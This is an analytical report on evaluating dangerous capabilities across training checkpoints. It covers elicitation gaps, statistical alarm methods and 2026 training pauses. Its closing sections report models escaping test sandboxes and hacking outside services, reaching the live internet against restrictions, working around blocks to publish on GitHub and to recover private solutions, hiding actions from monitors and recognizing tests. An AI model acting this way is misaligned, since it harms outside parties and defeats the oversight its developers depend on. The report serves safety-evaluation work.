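C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. F, A and B set the floor and the upper and lower limits, and the β terms are constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a model without hints. The ratio β₂/β₁ measures how much extra training compute would have the same effect as a hint. If the ratio were 4, showing a model half of a solution would raise its accuracy as much as multiplying its training compute by 100.

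The best version of the method used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the school-mathematics accuracy of a model trained with 10^23. Its forecast was within 3 points of the true figure, 25.9 percent, while a forecast from the same models without hints was off by 13 points. Across several model families and benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

A developer could do the same with hazardous questions if experts wrote the solutions. Each question would be run with no hint, a short hint and a long hint. Rising scores with hints might give warning while the score without hints was still zero. But van Adrichem and colleagues compared separately trained models of different sizes, and did not test whether the curve holds between checkpoints in a single run or when training switches from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

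Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, came closer to measuring the gap between raw and elicited scores across a run. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and gave copies of checkpoints saved along the way full reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The checkpoint at 4 billion tokens solved about 2 percent of school-mathematics questions at the first attempt before reinforcement learning, and about 18 percent after it. Judged by its raw score alone, that checkpoint would have seemed barely able to do mathematics.

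Reinforcement learning was less effective on the harder MATH benchmark. A model four times as large started from a higher score but gained no more from the training. Adding 10 billion tokens of math- and reasoning-rich text to pretraining increased the gain substantially. The gap between raw and elicited scores therefore depended on the model's pretraining data as well as its capability, and changing the data during a run could widen the gap for one subject without affecting others.

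Some runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens made no progress, depending on the random seed, and the figures above exclude them. A developer who tried this kind of elicitation only once on an early checkpoint could easily conclude that there was no capability to find.

Bansal and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Fine-tuning lowered the model's average scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them about the same. A copy fine-tuned on virology solutions might therefore do worse on hacking than the checkpoint it came from, which is a reason to use each fine-tuned copy only for the hazard it was tuned on.

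Checkpoints with higher raw scores generally scored higher after reinforcement learning too, which suggests that a raw score has some predictive value. But when *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared six mid-training set-ups that started from the same model, strong performance immediately after mid-training did not by itself identify the set-up that would do best after reinforcement learning. These results are compatible, because a raw score can separate a weak checkpoint from a much stronger one even if it can't rank several of similar ability.

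How much reinforcement learning adds may depend on the skill. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) concludes from controlled experiments that reinforcement learning produces gains beyond what the base model could reach in 128 attempts only when pretraining has not covered the task heavily and the training problems are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Hazardous skills may well meet the first condition, since they depend on specialized material. A developer that trained its model on progressively harder agent tasks would be trying to meet the second.

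In the experiments in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), skills appeared abruptly, at points in training that varied with the model's random starting weights. Each skill appeared when the model learned a particular attention pattern, meaning a way of choosing which earlier text to use. Copying that pattern into an earlier checkpoint could make the skill appear there too. An early checkpoint may therefore have almost everything a skill requires and still score no better than guessing.

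### Expert testers and automated scores

Automated scores are hard to compare with expert red-teaming of the same finished model, because developers seldom state in their system cards what they would have concluded from the scores alone. The scores suggested more danger than the other assessment in some published cases and less in others, and not all of these cases involve red-teaming in the strict sense.

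Sequitur Research found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology capabilities that OpenAI's own tests didn't show. OpenAI placed the model at its High threshold for biology anyway, so the disagreement doesn't seem to have changed its classification. But it would have mattered during training, because a developer watching only its own tests would have seen nearly flat scores and had no reason to begin a full assessment.

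Trials with people also contributed to Anthropic's early 2025 warning about its next model, though the card does not separate the trials' influence from that of the automated scores.

In the small laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, a high virology score did not translate into a measurable benefit for novices on the core tasks.

In other cases, people change what a score means without changing the score. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of a network that controls industrial equipment. AISI reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle the industrial ones. A script would record the failure as an inability to attack industrial systems. If the script also recorded where each attempt ended, someone who looked at the record could see where the model got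 stuck.

Experts can also be wrong. In the auditing game, people with test scores, transcripts and weeks of combined working time cleared a model that was underperforming across the board and wrongly suspected three others. Expert review is most useful when it produces something others can check, such as a working exploit that the script missed. An impression that a model is holding back is much weaker evidence.

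### Adding a fixed allowance

Weak elicitation is hard to correct by adding the same number of points to every checkpoint's score, or by lowering the alert threshold by that amount, because the shortfall differs between models. In the Cybench results, an allowance of 10 points would have been about right for DeepSeek V4 Flash, almost 9 points too small for Claude Opus 4.8 and more than 7 points too large for GPT-5.5. Those results come from a single benchmark, and only the budget changed.

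Simple arithmetic gives another reason for doubt. The table compares one attempt per task with 16 attempts, assuming that a checkpoint has the same chance of solving every task in a suite and that its attempts are independent.

| Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 14 points |
| 10% | 81% | 71 points |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 50 points |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 10 points |

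As the model improves, the gap grows quickly and then shrinks. An allowance of 14 points would be far too small for a checkpoint that solves 10 percent of tasks on the first attempt. The gap is widest, at about 78 points, for a checkpoint that solves about 17 percent of tasks on the first attempt. An allowance of 78 points would cover that case, but with an alert threshold of 60 percent, it would raise an alert for a checkpoint that had solved nothing. Real suites mix easy and hard tasks, which makes the gap less extreme, but it still varies as the model improves.

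The causes of the gap will probably also change during training. Early in pretraining, much of it probably comes from the model's inability to follow instructions. Instruction tuning should remove most of that. Safety training can then add refusals, and reinforcement learning can produce a model that makes good use of larger budgets than the test allows. Deliberate underperformance, if it occurs, requires a model capable enough to attempt it. An allowance estimated in one phase could therefore be too large or too small in the next.

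A developer can do better by measuring a separate allowance for each hazard and phase of training. It could take a few checkpoints from each phase, apply the full range of elicitation methods (fine-tuning on demonstrations, better tools, many long attempts) and compare the results with the automated scores. The largest gap it found for a hazard would be a reasonable allowance until the next measurement. When the raw score is near zero, an allowance is of little use, and hints or replayed solutions would be more informative.

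Nobody appears to have published such measurements for a dangerous skill across a frontier training run. Bansal and colleagues measured mathematical skill in models of up to four billion parameters, and describe a test at frontier scale as essential future work. Anthropic's six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet don't cover pretraining. A company that has kept the checkpoints of a finished run could fill this gap without delaying any current training, by eliciting each old checkpoint and comparing the results with the scores its script recorded during the run.

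## Statistical theory of alarms and repeated testing

A developer that has measured the elicitation gap still has to decide which scores should raise an alarm. The obvious tool is a significance test, which treats a high score as a real change if chance alone would rarely produce it. A false alarm rate of 1 percent is reasonable for a single test before release, but a developer that tests 200 checkpoints takes that risk 200 times. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

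1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87,

or about 87 percent. On average there will be two false alarms in the run.

### Correlated checkpoints and many tests

Errors at neighbouring checkpoints are usually correlated, because the models are similar and answer the same questions. Suppose a run has 200 checkpoints, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 87 percent. If the scores err together in blocks of ten, the run has only 20 independent chances of a false alarm, and the overall chance falls to 18 percent. The expected number of false alarms is still two, because a block that errs produces ten in a row. Someone reading the log might take those ten high scores as strong evidence when they all have the same cause.

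Medical statisticians met the problem of repeated testing when doctors began checking the results of trials before the trials had finished. Each check includes all the earlier data, so the results of successive checks are strongly correlated. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) calculated how often repeated tests at the 5 percent level would find a difference between two equally good treatments.

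| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm, accumulating data | Chance of a false alarm, independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | Almost 100% |

Correlation slows the increase, but with enough tests a false alarm still becomes almost certain.

Running several tests on each checkpoint produces more false alarms. Ten tests on each of 200 checkpoints make 2,000 comparisons, with an average of 20 false alarms at the 1 percent level. The simplest correction is to divide the 1 percent by 2,000, which raises the alarm threshold from 2.3 to 4.4 standard errors above the expected score. If the standard error is 5 points, the developer would ignore any rise of less than 22 points, a threshold far too high for most hazards.

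### Spreading an error budget over the run

A less wasteful correction starts with a total false alarm rate for the whole run and decides how much of it each test may use. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson argued that a trial's protocol should fix the number and timing of these tests in advance. Lan and DeMets later removed that restriction with a spending function, which sets how much of the error budget a trial may have used by each stage. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give two common versions. For a budget of 5 percent, with t as the completed fraction of the trial, they are

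Pocock type: 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Fraction completed | Budget used, Pocock type | Budget used, O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

At each checkpoint, the developer works out how much of the run is complete and spends the increase in the allowed false-alarm probability since the last test. With the Pocock-type spending function, if the first test is at 25 percent of the run and the second is at 50 percent, the second can use 1.3 percentage points. A trial statistician would convert this into a critical value using the known correlation between successive results. That correlation is unknown for checkpoints, but the developer can use 1.3 percent as the significance level for that test. This keeps the total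 chance of a false alarm to at most 5 percent however the errors are correlated, but it loses some sensitivity.

The O'Brien–Fleming type requires extreme early results to justify stopping, which suits trials because early patients may be unrepresentative. In a training run, it would leave almost none of the allowed false-alarm probability for early checkpoints. The Pocock type seems safer for a hazard suite because the developer most needs to hear about surprises like a large early jump.

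The method allows extra tests, which helps when training changes phase. DeMets and Lan report that adding tests because results are approaching the limit has little effect on the error rate with the usual functions, although deliberate abuse could double the rate. The method needs a planned end, so a developer that extends its run by a month will have no allowable error left for that month unless it reserved some.

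### Cumulative sum charts

With an error budget, the developer still judges each checkpoint's score separately, and a small but persistent rise may never produce one score high enough to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum chart, which Page introduced in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), adds up the evidence from successive scores:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + y_i − k).

Here y_i is the difference between a checkpoint's score and its forecast, divided by the usual random variation. The constant k is subtracted at each checkpoint so that ordinary fluctuations don't build up. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting k to half the shift the user wants to detect. The sum can't fall below zero, and it triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit h.

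In the invented series below, scores normally vary by 2 points, k is 0.5 and h is 5. From checkpoint 5 on, the model learns faster than the developer predicted.

| Checkpoint | Forecast | Score | y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 19 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 24 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 23 | 22 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 24 | 27 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 25 | 27 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 26 | 30 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
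| 8 | 27 | 28 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 28 | 31 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 29 | 33 | 2.0 | 5.5, alarm |

No score is more than 4 points above its forecast, so testing each score separately at the 1 percent level, which requires a difference of 4.7 points, would have raised no alarm. The chart raises an alarm at the sixth high score.

Engineers choose h based on the average run length, which the statistical software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before the chart signals. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. For the settings above, with independent, normally distributed errors, a standard approximation gives about 940 checkpoints between false alarms and a delay of about 10 checkpoints after a shift of one standard deviation. The chance of a false alarm in a run of 200 checkpoints is about 19 percent. Raising h to 6 lowers that chance to about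 7 percent and adds two checkpoints to the delay.

These figures depend on a good description of the noise. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used a cumulative sum to detect when a language model begins making things up. A version that assumed normally distributed data took 41 tokens to react, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.3, because the assumption was wrong for the 33 measurements it combined.

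Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that a monitor with a fixed baseline flags normal learning, while one whose baseline follows recent data can miss a slow change. An accurate forecast made before training avoids both problems, but the chart still detects only departures from that forecast. If the developer correctly predicts that its model will become dangerous, the sum may stay near zero throughout, so the developer also needs a fixed alert threshold.

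*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) is the closest published use of cumulative sums on training checkpoints. It applied them, along with other change-point methods, to a small language model to look for the training steps at which its preference for grammatical sentences shifted, using 1,000 sentence pairs for each type of grammar. The study shows that cumulative sums can be run on checkpoint data, but not how well they would warn of a hazard.

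### Confidence sequences

Checking results too often can also cause errors within a single checkpoint's test. If a script checks the score after every question and stops when an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval looks conclusive, the interval will miss the true score more than 5 percent of the time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct together with a stated probability, so the tester can look and stop at any time. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula that, for independent pass-or-fail questions, becomes

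score ± 0.85 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/α)) / t),

where t is the number of questions so far and α is the permitted error rate.

With 100 questions and an error rate of 5 percent, the margin is 20 points, compared with about 10 for an ordinary interval on a score near 50 percent. Howard and colleagues give other formulas that keep the interval less than twice as wide as an ordinary one.

Suppose the alert threshold is 39 percent. Testing can stop after about 70 questions for a checkpoint scoring 15 percent, because the top of its interval is then below 39 percent. A checkpoint scoring 35 percent would need about 2,700 questions. The script therefore runs more questions on checkpoints that score close to the threshold.

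The developer should start a new sequence for each checkpoint rather than pool all the checkpoints into one, because a pooled sequence tracks the running average of the true score. If a model scores 10 percent at 50 checkpoints and then 60 percent at the next ten, the average is only 18 percent. The developer should also divide the error budget among the sequences. For 200 checkpoints and a total budget of 5 percent, this widens the margin at 100 questions from 20 to 26 points, which is a fairly small loss of precision.

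Several recent papers apply these ideas to AI evaluation. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses past results to choose questions, with a method meant to keep the interval valid even if predictions from those results are wrong. This would be valuable for a frontier checkpoint, where such predictions are least reliable. *CELEUS* (2026) splits the permitted error into one part for asking only some of the questions in a bank and another for the difference between the bank and the wider population of tasks.

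CELEUS builds its intervals from e-processes, which work like a series of bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that a stake of $1 ever grows to $100 is at most 1 percent. *E-valuator* (2025) uses this kind of evidence to check AI agents as they work, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses it for audits in which earlier results guide the choice of later cases. Detecting a change is harder. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), existing change detectors of this type need data with a special structure and can't monitor a single ordinary stream.

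None of these papers tests the method on dangerous capabilities across a frontier training run. The mathematics should apply where its assumptions hold, but the size of the savings is uncertain.

### Deriving an alert threshold

These methods control random error, but they don't determine what score should start a full assessment. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes deriving capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk. In its fictional example, a model that reaches 60 percent on Cybench needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of causing $500 million in damage below 1 percent.

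Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold of 60 percent, measured after strong elicitation. A full assessment takes three weeks, including the wait for staff, and the model gains 2 points a week if training continues. The assessment has to start when the model's strongly elicited score is 54. If the script's scores are 15 points lower than strongly elicited ones, the alarm should go off at 39:

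alert threshold = capability threshold − (weekly growth × weeks until the assessment ends) − elicitation allowance

60 − (2 × 3) − 15 = 39.

Each of these numbers is uncertain. The table changes one at a time.

| Quantity | Plausible range | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | 55 to 65 points | 34 to 44 |
| Weekly growth | 4 to 1 points | 33 to 42 |
| Time until the assessment ends | 5 to 2 weeks | 35 to 41 |
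| Elicitation allowance | 25 to 10 points | 29 to 44 |

If every quantity takes its worst value, the alert threshold falls to 10, and most late checkpoints would probably set off the alarm. The developer can use a less extreme margin by treating the errors as independent. Suppose the standard deviations are 3 points for the capability threshold, 1 point a week for growth, 1 week for the assessment, 5 points for elicitation and 3 points for noise in the score. The combined standard deviation is then about 7.5 points. To be 95 percent sure of an alarm in time, the developer would have to lower the alert threshold by 12 points, from 39 to 27. Elicitation accounts for almost half of the combined variance, so the best way to avoid such a low threshold is to measure the elicitation gap more precisely.

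However, the errors may not be independent. A new training method could both speed up growth and widen the elicitation gap, and then 27 would still be too high.

The formula also counts growth only until the assessment ends. If the developer then needs four more weeks to install better security and keeps training during that time, the threshold drops from 39 to 31. If it pauses training as soon as the alarm goes off, the growth term disappears and the threshold rises to 45. A developer can therefore accept either more alarms or a firmer commitment to pause.

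### The cost of false and missed alarms

A false alarm takes up staff time and, if training stops, leaves hardware idle. A missed alarm leaves a dangerous model under weak protection. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of an unnecessary response and M the loss that the response would prevent. Responding is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M).

No developer appears to have published these costs, so the figures below are invented, including an assumed loss of $500 million. Leaving a cluster of 50,000 chips idle for ten days would cost $24 million at $2 per chip per hour.

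| Response | Cost if unnecessary | Worthwhile if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Retest | $30,000 | 0.006% |
| Full assessment | $500,000 | 0.1% |
| Tighter security | $5 million | 1% |
| Ten-day pause | $24 million | 4.6% |

The formula overstates the value of the retest, which alone prevents nothing. But the differences in cost are large enough to justify low-cost responses on weak evidence, and even a pause can be justified without the danger being likely.

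False alarms also make people trust later alarms less. Suppose one run in ten produces a dangerous model, and the suite detects it 90 percent of the time. If 87 percent of safe runs have a false alarm, only about one in ten runs with an alarm is dangerous, and staff will soon learn to assume that alarms are false. If the developer cuts the false alarm rate to 5 percent of safe runs without losing sensitivity, about two in three runs with an alarm are dangerous.

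A false alarm burdens the developer with an unnecessary pause, while much of the harm from a missed alarm would fall on the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), discussing thresholds for outside audits, notes that stakeholders may tolerate different balances between unnecessary and insufficient scrutiny. A developer that considers only its own losses will probably set its alert threshold too high.

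### Graded responses

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists possible responses to an alarm in a deployed system, including recalibration, human review and suspending a feature. A training run with the thresholds above could use the following responses.

| Trigger | Response | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| One score of 39 or more | Retest within a day, on new questions | Continues |
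| Retest confirms the score | Start a full assessment and restrict access to the weights | Continues |
| Score of 45 before the assessment ends | Pause, because strong elicitation might already give 60 | Stops |
| Full assessment finds 60 or more | Install the required safeguards | Resumes when they are ready |

Retesting a checkpoint after an alarm removes most random false alarms. If each test has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of two in a row is 0.01 percent, and the chance of at least one false alarm across 200 checkpoints falls from 87 to 2 percent. The retest needs new questions because reusing the old ones would repeat any error they caused. Retesting also misses some real hazards. If each test independently detects a hazard 80 percent of the time, both detect it only 64 percent of the time, so the developer might combine the two scores instead of requiring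 both tests to raise an alarm.

A retesting policy should fix the number of retests in advance. A checkpoint whose true score is exactly at the threshold has about an even chance of scoring below it on each test. With three retests, the chance of at least one score below the threshold is about 87.5 percent, and a team under pressure to continue training may stop retesting when it gets one. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends agreeing on thresholds when designing an evaluation, not while reading its results.

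Tightening security before the assessment ends makes sense because the checkpoint already exists and someone could steal it. Pausing training prevents further capability growth but does not protect stored weights.

In medicine, a trial doesn't automatically end when it crosses a statistical limit. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial passed its limit at the sixth of seven planned analyses, with a test statistic of 2.82 against a limit of 2.23. DeMets and Lan report that its monitoring board stopped the trial only after considerable discussion and further calculations. Pocock thought that doctors would not accept a significance test as the only reason to stop a trial.

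Developers have good reason to reverse that order in a training run. Ending a trial is hard to undo, but a developer can resume training from the last checkpoint, so it can pause first and discuss the evidence afterwards. Campos and colleagues go further and, if a model passes a capability threshold, would pause development until the required controls are in place.

Most companies have not committed so firmly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve frameworks it examined use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Under such a framework, managers could still be discussing an alert raised at a score of 39 when the score passes 45.

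## Training runs slowed or paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed or stopped work on their most capable models in 2026. OpenAI's Astra was the only case in which a company acted mainly because tests had found a dangerous capability. Most of the other pauses followed something a model had done, often during testing.

### The Astra determination

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, attributes this conclusion to internal evaluations from the previous few days and to expert assessments.

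OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights, while other work continued. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent during training, evaluation and use. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

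Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that the August finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development only for models that have reached that threshold, so the company acted sooner than it had to. But it stopped only part of the work, which is less than the full halt the rule describes.

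The fuller assessment took until 1 September, 25 days after the announcement. It combined automated benchmarks with work by experts. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On this test, Astra took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens.

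During this second test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on unknown flaws. A script that checked only whether each attack worked would have recorded another success and missed that the flaws were new. The experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and built working attacks from them.

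It is unclear whether an automated score was the first warning sign. OpenAI's August post mentions evaluations and experts together, and neither post gives an alert threshold, the checkpoint tested or any scores from earlier in training. It is plausible that high scores led to expert review and that people then made the decision.

OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training after a security incident in July, so the model was probably already in training before the August evaluations. Larger reinforcement learning runs for later versions were still to come. The tests therefore affected decisions in the middle of development, as supporters of early testing want. But without earlier scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra could have passed the same tests weeks before, while OpenAI was training it under weaker security.

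### What prompted each pause

| Case | What prompted it | What stopped | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Unwanted actions in internal use | Staff access to the model | Limited access, after new tests and monitoring |
| OpenAI, after the July attack on Hugging Face | Models broke out of a test | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | After two weeks |
| Astra, 7 August | Test results and expert assessments | Work below the new security standard | One workload at a time |
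| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The July attack and the Astra findings | The whole run | 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorized actions by models | Some training of unreleased models | After several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A model reached the internet during training | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 1 October, except for the model involved |
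| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of the next model | Planned for January |

### After the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, two models without their usual guardrails broke out of the test environment and into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content. The database held answers to the test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

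Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the research model was the main driver of the attack. OpenAI later deactivated the model, according to a second article in Fortune (2026).

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and disclosed this on 18 August.

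OpenAI's August announcement cites both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but its September post describes the two-week pause as a response to the attack. The pause is therefore better evidence of how the company reacts to a security failure than to a capability score.

The largest planned run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI first carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards, then restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements. Four days later, it announced that Astra had reached Critical. To restart the run, OpenAI had to show that its protection was now good enough for the ability the model already had. A lower capability score wasn't a condition, since further training was unlikely to make the model worse at hacking.

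Axios reports that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the attack. OpenAI's investigation also found that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment, and that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. A record of how each checkpoint behaved might have shown this trend even if hacking scores had not, since an agent can become more willing to attack its surroundings without becoming better at it.

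Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the pause covered higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, and the company also halted external cyber evaluations. Halting those evaluations reduced one danger, but it would also have limited what Anthropic learned about its models' hacking ability.

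### The halt after 20 September

OpenAI's most abrupt pause came after a model bypassed restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet during a harmless training task. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the model had to find information about the author of a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it got onto the live internet and sent questions to a public chatbot.

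OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt. The monitoring produced an alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had correctly penalized the behaviour. A penalty makes an action less likely in future, but the training algorithm applies it only after the model has acted.

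OpenAI decided to restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its defences further. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and they succeeded in several ways, some of which relied on previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether a persistent agent could find a more difficult route.

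The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

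None of the published reasons for the stop or the restart involved a capability score. A suite run on every checkpoint might have shown beforehand that the model could get around network restrictions, which would have been useful to whoever wrote the safety case. But it would not have shown that the model would do so to answer a trivia question.

### A model whose conduct escaped the tests

OpenAI built the long-horizon model to work alone for very long periods, and announced in May that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The model challenges automated suites more directly because OpenAI had tested it before giving staff access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes unwanted behaviour during limited internal use that the existing deployment evaluations had missed.

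In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to post the results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions blocking it. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

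OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. People can keep using what a model has published even after the model is taken offline.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that blocked it. Some of the steps would have looked acceptable on their own, and only the whole sequence showed what the model was trying to do. A test that stops after a few minutes, or evaluates each action separately, would probably miss this behaviour even if it were run on every checkpoint.

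OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations based on what had gone wrong. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention. The replay was a reasonable test of known failures but provided little evidence about new ones.

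OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", but developers can improve a suite by adding tests based on the incidents. The company said that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. A developer could add such tests partway through a run and score the saved checkpoints again to see when the behaviour began.

### Testing as a source of danger

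Several of the summer's incidents began in evaluations. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that, days after the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic said three Claude models had reached the internet from an evaluation environment and hacked outside organizations. Soon after, the UK's AISI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organizations during testing. Meta also disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) attributes that hack to a mistake by an independent company testing the model for Meta.

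Hacking tests are particularly risky because the developer asks the model to attack something, often with safeguards removed so that refusals don't hide the model's ability. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they were not active during the test. The helpful-only checkpoints that give the most accurate scores are therefore among the most dangerous to run.

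OpenAI's monitoring of these tests was also incomplete. It had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and had monitored not all of the other jobs in which a model used tools. Its August monitoring rules now cover such tests on its most capable models.

Testing every checkpoint multiplies this exposure. Suppose a model escapes in one of every 10,000 attempts at a hacking task, a rate invented for illustration. If the developer runs the suite of 1,600 attempts from the cost estimates once, on the finished model, the chance of at least one escape is about 15 percent. If the developer runs it on 1,000 checkpoints, it should expect about 160 escapes. Most early checkpoints would be too weak to escape, but even if only the last 100 could, the expected number would still be 16.

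In practice, the attempts would not be independent. One mistake in setting up the test environment could expose every attempt until somebody noticed it, while a well-built environment might contain them all. Isolation is therefore the most important thing to get right before automating the tests. Running the hacking tasks on only every twentieth checkpoint, as in the cheaper scheme above, would also reduce the exposure.

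The tendency to break out can change from one model to the next. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a simulated test with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did, although it is better at hacking. The result may overstate how well Astra would behave elsewhere, because Apollo Research had found signs that it often recognized tests.

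### Who could stop a run

Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations. In its August posts, OpenAI didn't name the people who ordered the pauses.

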